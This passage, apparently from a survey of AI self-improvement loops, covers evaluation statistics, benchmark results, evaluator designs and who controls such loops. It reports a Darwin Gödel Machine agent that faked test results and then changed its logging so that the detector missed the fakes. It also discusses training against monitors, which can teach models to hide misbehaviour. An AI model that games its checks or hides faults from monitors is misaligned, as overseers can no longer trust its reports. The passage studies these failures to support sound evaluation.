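| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

Based on the squared correlations, an agent's own score accounts for between 8% and 20% of the variation, and the clade estimate accounts for between 26% and 76%. Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate to avoid predicting a result from itself.

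The comparison is less clear than it looks because each method grew its own tree of agents, so the predictors weren't ranking the same candidates. A single agent's score is also based on few tests, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong. The clade estimate pools tests from many agents, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. Either way, an agent's own score is a weak guide for picking parents. The clade estimate can't help with a new agent, though, because it depends on results from descendants.

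The Huxley-Gödel Machine also found slightly better agents. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA raised this to 50.0%, the DGM to 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 56.7%, which is two tasks more than the DGM. The reduction in computation is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the DGM, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Some of the reduction comes from running tests in parallel and from no longer giving a fixed batch of tests to agents that keep failing.

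A longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had never used, the same agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The leading human-designed agent scored 39.6% with the same model, solving one task fewer. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level agent design, which is fair because the difference is too small to show that either agent is better.

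### How far a gain carries

One set of unseen tasks shows only whether a gain carries over to tasks of that kind. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of three improvement methods on six games that were increasingly different from the training tasks, for 18 combinations in total. ACE keeps a written playbook, AHE revises prompts, tools and control code, and HyperAgents edits the agent's whole code repository. The model's weights stayed fixed.

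| Level | What the agent faces | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | The same instances again | 10 | 8 |
| G1 | New instances, same difficulty | 16 | 2 |
| G2 | Harder instances | 14 | 4 |
| G3 | Another game in the same capability category | 9 | 7 |
| G4 | A game in another category (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Two of the G3 comparisons showed no change. The benchmark reports gains as the share of remaining headroom that the agent closed,

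HCI = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

The index makes games with different scales comparable, but it exaggerates changes near the top of the scale. When AHE's replay score on one game fell from 0.903 to 0.728, the index was −179%.

A self-improvement loop can get worse at a task it has already seen while improving in general. In one case, ACE on a minesweeping game, the G0 replay score fell from 0.239 to 0.193 while the score on new instances rose from 0.134 to 0.316. This is surprising if one expects a system to fit its training tasks before it generalises. The two scores don't measure the same agent, because replays happen during training and the tests on new instances come after it, but a team still can't infer one result from the other.

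HyperAgents scored much higher on new instances of a combat game after training on varied instances (1.433) than after training on one fixed instance (0.772). Training on harder instances did not help on hard tests, where it scored 1.195 after training on mixed difficulty and 1.314 after training on varied instances of medium difficulty.

The G3 results show why it is hard to claim that a named capability has improved. Xu and colleagues class both the minesweeping game and a rule-discovery game called Hero as reasoning games. Training on Hero improved all three agents at minesweeping, but training on minesweeping made all three slightly worse at Hero. If training had strengthened one shared reasoning capability, training on either game should have improved performance on the other. The "reasoning" label probably covers several capabilities, or some of the changes were useful for only one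 game. Scores for two games also rest on only five fixed tasks each.

Xu and colleagues also sorted the 915 changes that the methods retained and found that none modified the improver, even though HyperAgents was allowed to. In a separate experiment that explicitly let the improver evolve, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the retained changes modified it. An agent in that experiment started at 0.751 on the combat game and reached 1.326 with an evolving improver and 1.207 with a fixed one. The fixed improver therefore produced most of the gain, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

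### One agent, three measures

*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) took several measurements of the same agent as it learned to play *Outer Wilds*, a video game about exploring a small solar system. The game suits this purpose because its world resets every 22 minutes and the player keeps only knowledge. The agent's model was fixed, but the agent carried written records from one episode to the next.

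After each of eight episodes, Yu and Tian counted the places the agent had reached and the "rumours" (short facts about the game world) it had uncovered. They also asked it 164 questions about the game. For each answer, the agent had to cite the moment in its recorded play when it learned the fact. Two language-model judges checked whether the recording supported the answer.

| Measure, for the agent using GPT-6.1 Sol | Early | After episode 8 |
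|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.6% (episode 1) | 26.8% |
| Correct answers with supporting evidence, as a share of all questions | 11.0% to 11.6% (episode 1) | 15.9% to 18.3% |
| Rumours uncovered | 9 (episode 3) | 9 |
| Places reached | 44 (episode 3) | 57 |
| Records in memory | 618 (episode 3) | 1,046 |

The ranges show the two judges' verdicts. The agent's knowledge nearly doubled when measured by correct answers, but it stopped learning after episode 3 when measured by rumours. At the end, its own evidence supported only 59% to 68% of its correct answers. The rest may have come from the model's training data, because the game has been on sale since 2019, or the agent may have learned the fact but cited the wrong moment.

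The benchmark's overall score adds a point for a correct answer with good evidence and subtracts one for a correct answer without it. Between the first and last episodes, this score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 under one judge and rose from 8.5 to 9.8 under the other. So whether the agent improved by this measure depended on the judge, even though the two judges almost always agreed on which answers were correct.

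Of the 21 answers that became correct after episode 3, 12 cited only evidence from earlier episodes. The agent may have been using its records better, or its answers may vary between attempts, which could also explain why the number of correct answers fell from 40 to 38 in episode 6. Yu and Tian ran each condition once and did not compare their judges' decisions with people's. They can't say why the rumours stopped, because weak planning, unreliable control of the character and lack of time could each have produced the same count.

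### How many tests are enough

A score on a finite set of tasks is an estimate, and small sets give very noisy ones. To separate a real gain of δ from noise by z standard errors, the number of tasks needed is

n = z²v / δ²

where v is the variance, on a single task, of the difference between the two versions. When both versions succeed about half the time and attempt different tasks, v is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For a gain of 3 percentage points at two standard errors, n = 4 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 2,200 tasks for each version.

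Even then, a real gain of exactly 3 points would pass this test only about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. Detecting the gain 80% of the time would take about 4,400 tasks per version.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, because tasks that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. For small gains, v is then roughly the share of tasks that exactly one version solves. The last column assumes this share is 20%.

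| Real gain | Different tasks, two standard errors | Different tasks, 80% chance of detection | Same tasks, two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,200 | 4,400 | 890 |
| 5 points | 800 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 10 points | 200 | 390 | 80 |

Repeated runs help too, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. On that example's figures, unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on a test of 164 problems, the smallest detectable difference was about 8 points when models were compared on the same problems, and between 2 and 4 points when repeated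 answers were also averaged.

These formulas assume that tasks are independent, but ten rewordings of one refund request are closer to one task than to ten. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all rewordings of a question as a single unit. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true margin of error 1.7 to 2.5 times the published one.

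When accuracy is near 50%, a score on 30 problems has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the old version solves 15 and the new one attempts a different 30, the new one must solve 23 to be two standard errors ahead. If both attempt the same 30 and their results differ on six, the new version must solve all six to be that far ahead. For paired pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, a 6–0 split in either direction happens about 3% of the time, but a split of 5–1 or wider happens about 22% of the time. A 30-problem test can therefore detect a very large gain or loss, but not the gains of a few points that most changes produce.

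Chance variation in test scores becomes a bigger problem when a loop tests many candidates and keeps the highest scorer. Suppose ten candidates all have a true success rate of 50% and each takes a 30-problem test. The best of them will score about 64% on average, and the best of 80 will score about 72%. The loop will record a gain of 14 or 22 points although nothing has improved. If that candidate becomes the next parent, later candidates will have to beat its inflated score.

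The Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest a similar effect. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent, which had not been selected for its score, barely changed, from 14.0% to 14.2%. The measured gain therefore shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5, which is still large. Part of the drop could be because the 50 tasks were unrepresentative, but one would expect a drop after selecting the agent with the highest score when scores are noisy.

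Picking the candidate with the highest score tends to inflate that score. A fresh test of the winner removes the inflation, as long as the loop doesn't use the new result to choose again. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead ranks its final candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rates, so an agent that passes 40 of 50 tests can rank above one that passes 9 of 10.

Comparing many systems at once creates false differences in the same way. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public leaderboard, corrected for the number of comparisons, and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

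### A minimal test protocol

Before changing the system, the team names the target capability and the smallest gain worth having, and works out how many test tasks it needs to detect that gain. It also tests the unchanged system against itself. If two runs of the same version score 5 points apart, a 5-point gain after the change doesn't show that the capability improved.

To test whether the target capability has improved, the old and new versions of the system attempt the same tasks, none of which the planner or improver has seen. Some should be harder than the training tasks or come from a different setting, since *SelfImprove-Bench* found gains that disappeared on such tasks. The self-improvement loop should have no access to the tasks or the scoring code, because an agent can raise its score by tampering with the detector used to score it, as one did in a separate Darwin Gödel Machine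 experiment. The tasks become a less independent test each time the team uses the results to pick a new target, so the team needs to replace them periodically.

A **regression set** tests the capabilities that the change was supposed to leave alone. A larger set can detect rarer new faults. If the system passes 300 independent tasks with no failures, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for misdirected refunds. A team that checks 20 capabilities separately should expect about one to appear changed by chance, so it should retest any apparent change before reacting.

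Each version attempts each task several times, and the team reports the average and its margin of error. Repeating the training or search also matters, because one run may have been lucky. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, though all three used the same 50 tasks.

To test whether the gain compounds in a later round, the team gives the old and new improvers identical copies of one agent, the same failure logs and the same budget, then compares the resulting agents on unseen tasks. If the starting agents differed, a better starting point could be mistaken for a better improver.

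The later round takes by far the most computing, because each complete run gives only one observation of an improver, however many tasks its agents attempt. If runs vary as much as those three did on Polyglot, three runs with each improver could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. On SWE-bench, where one run took two weeks, those six runs would take 12 weeks if done one after another.

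## What happens when the loop optimises the signal

A problem signal with a steady error rate can still be useful. Suppose a customer-service agent sometimes tells customers it has sent a refund when it hasn't. A detector searches for the words "I have sent your refund" in conversations with no matching payment. The agent uses those words in 80% of its false claims, so the detector misses the other 20%. A team that has measured the miss rate can allow for it.

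Suppose the loop rewards the agent for every conversation that the detector doesn't flag. The agent can earn the reward by making sure that the payment goes through, or by rewording its promise as "your money is on its way". If it changes only the wording, customers receive as many false promises as before, but the detector's miss rate rises from 20% to 100% even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

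### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In an improvement loop, this can happen because the loop selects on noise or because behaviour changes, and the two problems need different remedies.

Selection on noise needs no change in any agent. It is the inflation that comes from keeping the highest of many noisy scores. If true success rates vary between candidates with a standard deviation of σ, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of ν, the share of a candidate's lead that is real is on average

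σ² / (σ² + ν²)

On a 30-problem test, ν is about 9 percentage points. If the candidates' true rates vary by only 3 points, the real share is 3² / (3² + 9²), or 10%. A candidate that scores 20 points above the average is then probably only about 2 points better, and should score about that much above average on a fresh test of the same kind.

A new test of the same kind won't expose the agent that reworded its promises, because the agent will pass again for the same reason. The team needs a different measurement, such as a comparison of what customers expected to receive with what the company paid. As a rough guide, a gain that shrinks when the team repeats the test was probably noise. If the gain persists but doesn't appear in a different measurement of the same problem, that suggests the agent has learned to satisfy the test.

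### An agent that defeated its detector

One documented case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. Its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to fabricate tool use when its context became very long. Instead of running a project's tests, it would write a command and a made-up result as ordinary text. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had called no tool. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix the problem.

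The detector relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever the agent used a tool. When the model invented a tool call, it imitated the log, including the markers, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had faked a call.

Each new agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the log contained no invented tool use, and a second point if it had also used tools in every call to the model. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

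The agent could edit its own code, including the lines that wrote the markers, and it received feedback from its logs. It had instructions not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that searched for the markers from the agent, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when those functions were visible.

Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and the system had then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a partial solution reached without gaming the score. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format, so the detector found no faked calls. The agent had not solved the underlying problem.

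A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which a programmer might make for good reasons. The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector. The loop would have rewarded the change either way, because a system that favours high scorers also favours exploits that arise by accident.

Zhang and colleagues say only that they "observed" the problem, and they print the code change. They probably noticed the problem by reading the code, since they monitored code changes and kept a record of each agent's ancestry. They could not have noticed it from the score, which was higher for agent 114 than for agent 96.

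Hiding the detector's code failed here because the detector depended on something the agent produced. Telling the agent to leave the markers alone also failed because nothing enforced the instruction. Recording tool calls in a separate program that the agent could not edit would have blocked this exploit, but perhaps not others.

### Validating against a detector and training against it

A team with an imperfect detector for some fault can include its verdict in the training reward, so that each update pushes the model towards passing. It can instead train without the detector, run it once at the end and discard any model that fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum for debates about AI, argues that these uses differ in kind. The post is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend,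 but the reasoning applies to any fault.

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate models, of which 200 (20%) are bad. The detector rejects 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 40 bad candidates and 720 good ones, so the share of bad candidates among those that pass is

40 / (40 + 720) = 5.3%

The calculation assumes that the detector's error rates are the same for the candidates it judges as for those the team used to measure them. That holds if the candidates were produced without reference to the detector. It fails once the team trains candidates to pass, because training can get a rejected bad candidate accepted either by removing its fault or by hiding it. The table shows what could happen to the 160 bad candidates that the detector would have caught, assuming that all the good ones also learn to pass.

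| Use of the detector | Candidates that pass | Bad ones among them | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| Training removes the fault in all 160 | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Training removes it in 80 and hides it in 80 | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Training hides it in all 160 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The last three rows have the same perfect pass rate, so the team can't use the detector to tell which of them has happened. In this example, training produces a better result than a final check only if it removes the fault in at least 92% of the candidates that the detector would have caught. To find out whether it has reached that level, the team needs a second detector that it kept out of training.

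The post compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence into French and pays the first who can. Bob uses the same test but puts up a poster offering the money to anyone who passes, so people who speak no French look up the translation and pass too.

The post's own figures are less favourable. If 90% of training methods produce a misaligned model and the test is right 90% of the time, half of the models that pass are still misaligned. The team would also need to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes, which is a heavy cost when training is expensive. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a final check raises the share of aligned models to just 2%.

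Commenters objected that candidates from one laboratory are not independent. In the extreme case, a team's candidates have an 80% chance of all being good and a 20% chance of all being bad. If the team keeps trying until one passes, it ends with a bad model 20% of the time, because even a bad batch will eventually produce a false pass. If it gives up after three failures, and the detector's errors are independent, about 11% of the models that pass are bad. The 5% figure applies if the team makes one attempt and accepts the result.

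As the post acknowledges, developers also use validation results to decide what to try next. This creates some pressure to pass the detector even if the detector's results never enter the training reward, and an improvement loop repeats the process for hundreds of rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its marker detector as a selection test, and nobody trained the model to evade it. But because the search favoured agents that scored well, the loop was still searching for agents that could pass the detector.

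Some researchers think the distinction between training and validation is too sharp. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already include many signals that correlate with good behaviour. Some signals are more useful in training and others for validation, and how well developers can measure the result depends on which signals they keep out of training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also argues that training against detectors can be useful when developers are studying how to remove misalignment, and that it will probably be more useful the more robust the detector is.

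OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. In September 2026 the company said it does not show that reasoning to automated graders.

### A fixed evaluator outside the loop

A common design is to keep the evaluator outside the loop, so that nothing inside the loop can change it. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) reviews systems that write and revise an agent's skills. In every one, someone other than the optimising agent chooses the test data, the scorer and the models that run the tasks, and the agent can't change them. CoEvoSkills improves a stand-in verifier along with the skills, but the real scorer stays fixed.

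The main argument for this design is that scores stay comparable between versions. If version 1 and version 9 of an agent take the same test, a rise from 70 to 80 means the agent improved, at least on that test. If the test has changed, the rise could instead mean that the test became easier. A loop that could rewrite its test could also raise its score by making the test easier, which is why Tan and colleagues put MetaRSI-v1's final evaluator out of the loop's reach. Chen and colleagues report that loops in which a model rewards itself end up exploiting their own judges. They also find that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare, because almost every new self-correcting system now bases its criticism on an external signal, such as a solver or the result of running code. They describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

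A fixed evaluator can still be gamed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's check for faked tool calls was fixed and hidden, and it was gamed anyway. Once most candidates pass nearly every test, the differences between their scores are also mostly luck, so the loop can't identify which changes helped. Some kinds of work, such as writing a scientific paper, have no benchmark to fix in place.

### An evaluator that improves with the agent

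The second design approach lets the grader change along with the agent. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's new behaviour exposes weaknesses in its grader, and that a better grader gives the agent more useful feedback. The system revises the agent in one round and the grader in the next. On four agent benchmarks, it did better than systems that improved the agent against a fixed grader.

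A grader that is itself being improved can also learn from exploits. If an agent discovers that the grader accepts confident nonsense, that nonsense can become a test case for the next grader. But the agent and grader may also adapt to each other in ways that keep the grader approving the work without the work getting any better.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to prevent this drift. The system comes from the University of Cambridge and its collaborators, and its name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, according to which species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which searches a tree of agents and favours those with successful descendants. Each branch of the tree is a workspace that holds the agents doing the tasks, the evaluators and the agent that edits them all. The search runs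 as follows:

1. The system freezes one evaluator for each kind of work that needs one, for example a reviewer for scientific papers.
2. For a period called an epoch, the search creates new versions of the workspace, and the frozen reviewer scores every paper that their writers produce. All writers in an epoch therefore face the same standard.
3. Meanwhile, the search also produces new reviewers. The system tests them on an anchor, which is a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with their accept or reject decisions.
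4. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the frozen one only if it does better on the anchor. Ties go to the incumbent.
5. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. It scores an agent's saved work again only when the search comes back to that agent.

In the fourth step, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does when it ranks its final candidates. It scores each evaluator at the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S is the number of examples the evaluator has judged correctly and F the number it has judged incorrectly. The evaluator's true accuracy is probably higher than this score. A challenger with 17 right out of 20 scores about 67% and loses to an incumbent with 80 right out of 100, which scores about 73%.

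If every estimate of accuracy on the anchor is within η of the truth, and the system picks the highest, then

accuracy of new evaluator ≥ accuracy of old evaluator − 2η

If accuracy estimates are off by up to 3 points, a replacement could be at most 6 points worse on the anchor. If the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor, there is no estimation error, and accuracy on the anchor rises with each replacement. Neither result applies to work that differs from the anchor.

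In a control experiment that kept the old scores, the rankings of agents before and after an evaluator was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator hardly affected the search. When the old scores were deleted, the ranking changed and did not return to its earlier order, though the strongest line of agents survived.

After each deletion, the system has to score old work again, so Iacob and colleagues make each epoch longer than the last to limit this repetition. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the previous one, a search with a budget of 1,000 evaluations has ten checkpoints and repeats at most about 2,000 scores. Replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could mean repeating around 500,000.

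### What the Red Queen Gödel Machine achieved

The comparison system uses the same kind of search but keeps its evaluators frozen. The table shows the best agent that each search found.

| Work | Trusted examples for the evaluator | Frozen evaluators | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | Accepted and rejected patches | 75.0% passed | 82.1% passed |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | Accepted and rejected code changes | 69.9% passed | 71.7% passed |
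| Scientific papers | Accept or reject decisions | 21.8% accepted by AI reviewers | 40.5% accepted by AI reviewers |
| Olympiad-level proofs | Human grades | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

Both programming benchmarks already have tests, and both systems use them to score the coder. The evolving evaluator is a code reviewer added to those tests. Iacob and colleagues explain that asking the reviewer usually takes one query, while testing the coder means running it through a whole task. On Polyglot, the search used between 1.35 and 1.72 times fewer tokens than its rival. Most accepted edits, 83% on DeepSWE and 90% on Polyglot, changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so work on one often affected the other.

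The DeepSWE result may rest on very few tasks. The two percentages equal 23/28 and 21/28, and other scores the paper reports for these coders are also multiples of 1/28. If the held-out set has 28 tasks, the two results differ by two tasks.

The improvement in paper writing looks much larger. With a similar amount of search to the comparison system, the Red Queen writer had 38.8% of its papers accepted, and the best writer, which took about five times as much search, reached 40.5%. But all four reviewers were AI systems, and their standards differed widely: one accepted 1% of the comparison writer's papers and another accepted 64%. One of the four was also the Red Queen system's own reviewer. Without it, the averages are about 26% for the comparison writer and 42% for the Red Queen writer with a similar amount of search, so most of the lead remains. The result shows that the writers became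 better at satisfying a range of AI reviewers, including some from outside their own search, but it doesn't establish that the papers themselves were better.

On proofs, the Red Queen system outscored the comparison system only after a long search, and a less expensive version scored exactly the same. The best version had a higher average mark than a hand-designed prover, 4.33 to 4.07, but produced fewer perfect proofs, 48.3% to 55.0%. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the hand-designed prover averaged slightly higher, 4.08 to 4.03. The standard errors are about 0.4, so these results don't show which prover is better.

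The Red Queen system also shows how a loop might repair an exploited evaluator. The reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Whenever the Red Queen system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in the labelled test set and 29% to 31% of those by the system's writers. It agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, less often than the more lenient reviewer.

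Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias towards AI-written work. That description is right if the two groups of papers are equally good. If the AI-written papers are worse, accepting both groups at the same rate is still too generous to them. If some of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance, the system rewarded reviewers for mistakes. Nobody had labelled those papers, so this part of the process relied on examples generated by the loop and on assumed verdicts.

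These results come from short searches. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, which announced the work, calls it preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can go.

### How many trusted examples a grader needs

The Red Queen system takes its anchors from existing collections of labelled work, which many teams don't have. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to build an evaluator from ten trusted examples.

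Double Ratchet improves an agent's skills together with the evaluator that judges them. The evaluator combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of drawback. An evolutionary search adds, changes and removes detectors, favouring combinations that agree with the ten reference items. It also uses consensus over a larger number of unlabelled outputs. Because the result is a list of specific checks, a person can inspect it more easily than the verdict of a single large model.

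Ten examples are weak evidence that an evaluator is accurate. Even if it agrees with all ten, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, and the agreement is weaker evidence still when the search has used those same examples to choose the evaluator. The system therefore audits the evaluator against a second set of trusted examples that the search never reads, which serves the same purpose as keeping one detector out of training.

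Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. They compared the agent's gain with the gain from the same skill loop when it used correct answers or the best available rubric:

gain retained = gain with the evolved evaluator / gain with the trusted one

Agents improved with the evolved evaluator gained between 88% and 110% as much as those improved with the trusted one. If the trusted evaluator raised an agent's score from 50 to 60, for example, the evolved one would raise it to between 58.8 and 61. For reports, the trusted evaluator was the best rubric available, which itself had a weakness.

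In the report-writing experiment, the skills evolved to exploit the rubric. An independent judge outside the loop caught the problem, and adding one detector to the evaluator fixed it. Another judge, which took the task into account, then compared the new reports with reports from before the skills evolved. It preferred the new ones in 77% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the safeguards based on trusted examples, the evaluator collapsed and no longer distinguished good work from bad, so consensus over unlabelled outputs was evidently not enough to keep it useful. Removing the process for managing the evaluator's detectors over time did not cause a collapse.

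Double Ratchet and the Red Queen system both let the loop change its evaluator, but not the trusted examples used to decide whether the new evaluator is acceptable. This gives the loop more room to improve than a fixed evaluator would, and it can need surprisingly few labels. However, the loop can't check anything the examples don't cover. If none of the ten reference reports contains an invented statistic, an evaluator could agree with all of them and still fail to catch invented statistics.

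Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor prevents drift but also limits the evaluation to what the anchor can already measure. They want to add further objectives and keep the anchor as a guardrail. Other designs may do without trusted examples. *Verify by Doing* (2026), for example, proposes improving an agent's work and its evaluation together without external feedback. Zhang and colleagues produced a collapse by removing their safeguards, which is a reason to test any such design against labelled examples before relying on it, and someone outside the loop would have to supply the labels.

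## Who decides: the right to choose and the power to choose

Several people may share the choice of what a system improves. Whoever supplies the trusted examples for a grader decides what the loop treats as a fault, even if they never see a proposed change. Someone else may pick the target, and another person may approve the result.

### Six decision rights

Control over an improvement loop consists of six rights. The table applies them to a customer-service agent and to SICA, the coding agent that edits its own code.

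| Right | Question for the customer-service agent | Who held the right in SICA |
|---|---|---|
| Define what counts as a problem | Is a correct but curt reply a fault? | The researchers, through the benchmarks and the utility formula |
| Pick the target | Do misdirected refunds come before long conversations? | The best agent so far |
| Pick the method | Should the team retrain the model or rewrite the search tool? | The same agent, within its own code |
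| Accept the change | May the new version serve customers? | The utility formula |
| Stop the loop | Who can halt all further changes after a bad release? | The researchers |
| Alter these rules | Who may redefine a fault, or hand any of these rights to someone else? | The researchers |

The right to stop the loop is broader than the power to stop a single run within it. SICA's built-in monitor can cancel a run that goes wrong, but the loop then continues.

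Having the right to make one decision gives limited control if others make the rest. SICA's agent picked its own targets, but the researchers' formula influenced which ones it picked. A person must approve each new version of CARE-31B, Keeta's customer-service model, but that person can only accept or reject what the earlier stages produced.

In MetaRSI-v1, one component decides which kind of change comes next, and another revises the policy behind those decisions. Tan and colleagues allow a human expert to take over either role, under the same rules and audit as a model. A laboratory could therefore let a model design changes while a person decides their order, or the reverse.

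The right to change the rules has the most lasting effect on what gets improved. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which proposes a scale of self-improvement for robots, separates running an improvement mechanism from changing it. Changing it means altering, for example, the objective, the selection criterion or the curriculum, and keeping the alteration for later rounds. An agent that decides to work on refunds this week has picked one target, but if it rewrites the ranking formula so that refunds always come first, it has also picked the target for the weeks that follow.

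### Ownership, autonomy and accountability

Owning a decision means having the right to make it. Autonomy is how much of the work a system does without help, and accountability concerns who must answer for the result. People often confuse these three, but each can change without the others.

An agent can have a lot of autonomy without choosing what to improve, as when it spends three weeks rebuilding a search tool because an engineer asked for one. A model with little autonomy can still choose the target every week if it ranks ten faults each Monday and engineers fix the top one. If refunds keep going to the wrong people because the model ranked that fault last, customers will complain to the company. Similarly, a manager who signs 200 proposals a day is responsible for all of them, though she can't have studied many.

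### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem in companies long before it arose with AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

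Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent who works for her. They face several possible projects that look alike at first. The principal investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E. The agent does the same with probability e. Anyone who doesn't learn everything learns nothing. The agent then recommends a project, and there are three possible outcomes:

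- The principal is informed and picks her own favourite, with probability E.
- Only the agent is informed, and the principal accepts his favourite, with probability (1 − E)e.
- Neither is informed and they do nothing, with probability (1 − E)(1 − e).

The agent's real authority is therefore (1 − E)e. The table shows how it changes with the principal's knowledge when the agent is informed 90% of the time.

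| | E = 0.1 | E = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal chooses | 10% | 60% |
| The agent in effect chooses | 81% | 36% |
| No project | 9% | 4% |

The principal signs every project in both columns, so an organisation chart would look the same.

These figures assume that an uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal. In the model, she has good reason to accept, because the agent's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing, while choosing blindly risks picking at least one project that would leave her much worse off. If the agent's proposals could also do serious harm, she might do better to refuse them.

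Aghion and Tirole describe a partial remedy in a footnote. Suppose one of three serious candidate projects would lose the principal money, and the agent can prove which one. The principal can refuse to sign until he has ruled that project out. She then avoids the bad project, though she still can't choose between the other two. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can check for herself, and not with soft information, such as a bare recommendation.

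Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so applying their model to an AI planner and a human reviewer is an inference. The part about knowledge seems to apply well. If the planner has read 10,000 episodes and the reviewer has read only a one-page summary, the planner is better informed, whether or not it has interests of its own.

The part about effort carries over less well. In the model, the agent works harder when he is more likely to get his way:

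(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Here b is what the agent's favourite project is worth to him, and g′(e) is the cost to him of a little more effort. If that cost rises in proportion to e, an increase in E from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts e from 0.9 to 0.4. The agent's real authority then falls to 0.16, but the principal also loses most of the agent's initiative. Aghion and Tirole see this loss as a main reason to delegate.

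A language model that proposes targets every round presumably won't put less effort into its proposals because a person rejected the last one, unless its training has rewarded it for getting proposals accepted. If rejection doesn't reduce its effort, a laboratory loses only reviewers' time by checking closely, and there is less reason to leave an AI planner alone than a human employee.

### What the right of approval is worth

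The model also gives a value for keeping the right to decide. In its simplest version, the principal and agent want the same project with probability α, and otherwise the agent's favourite is worth nothing to her. Count her own favourite as worth 1. If she keeps the right, her expected gain before the cost of investigating is

E + (1 − E)eα

If she gives the right away, the agent picks his favourite whenever he is informed. When only she is informed, he follows her suggestion. Her expected gain is then

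eα + (1 − e)E

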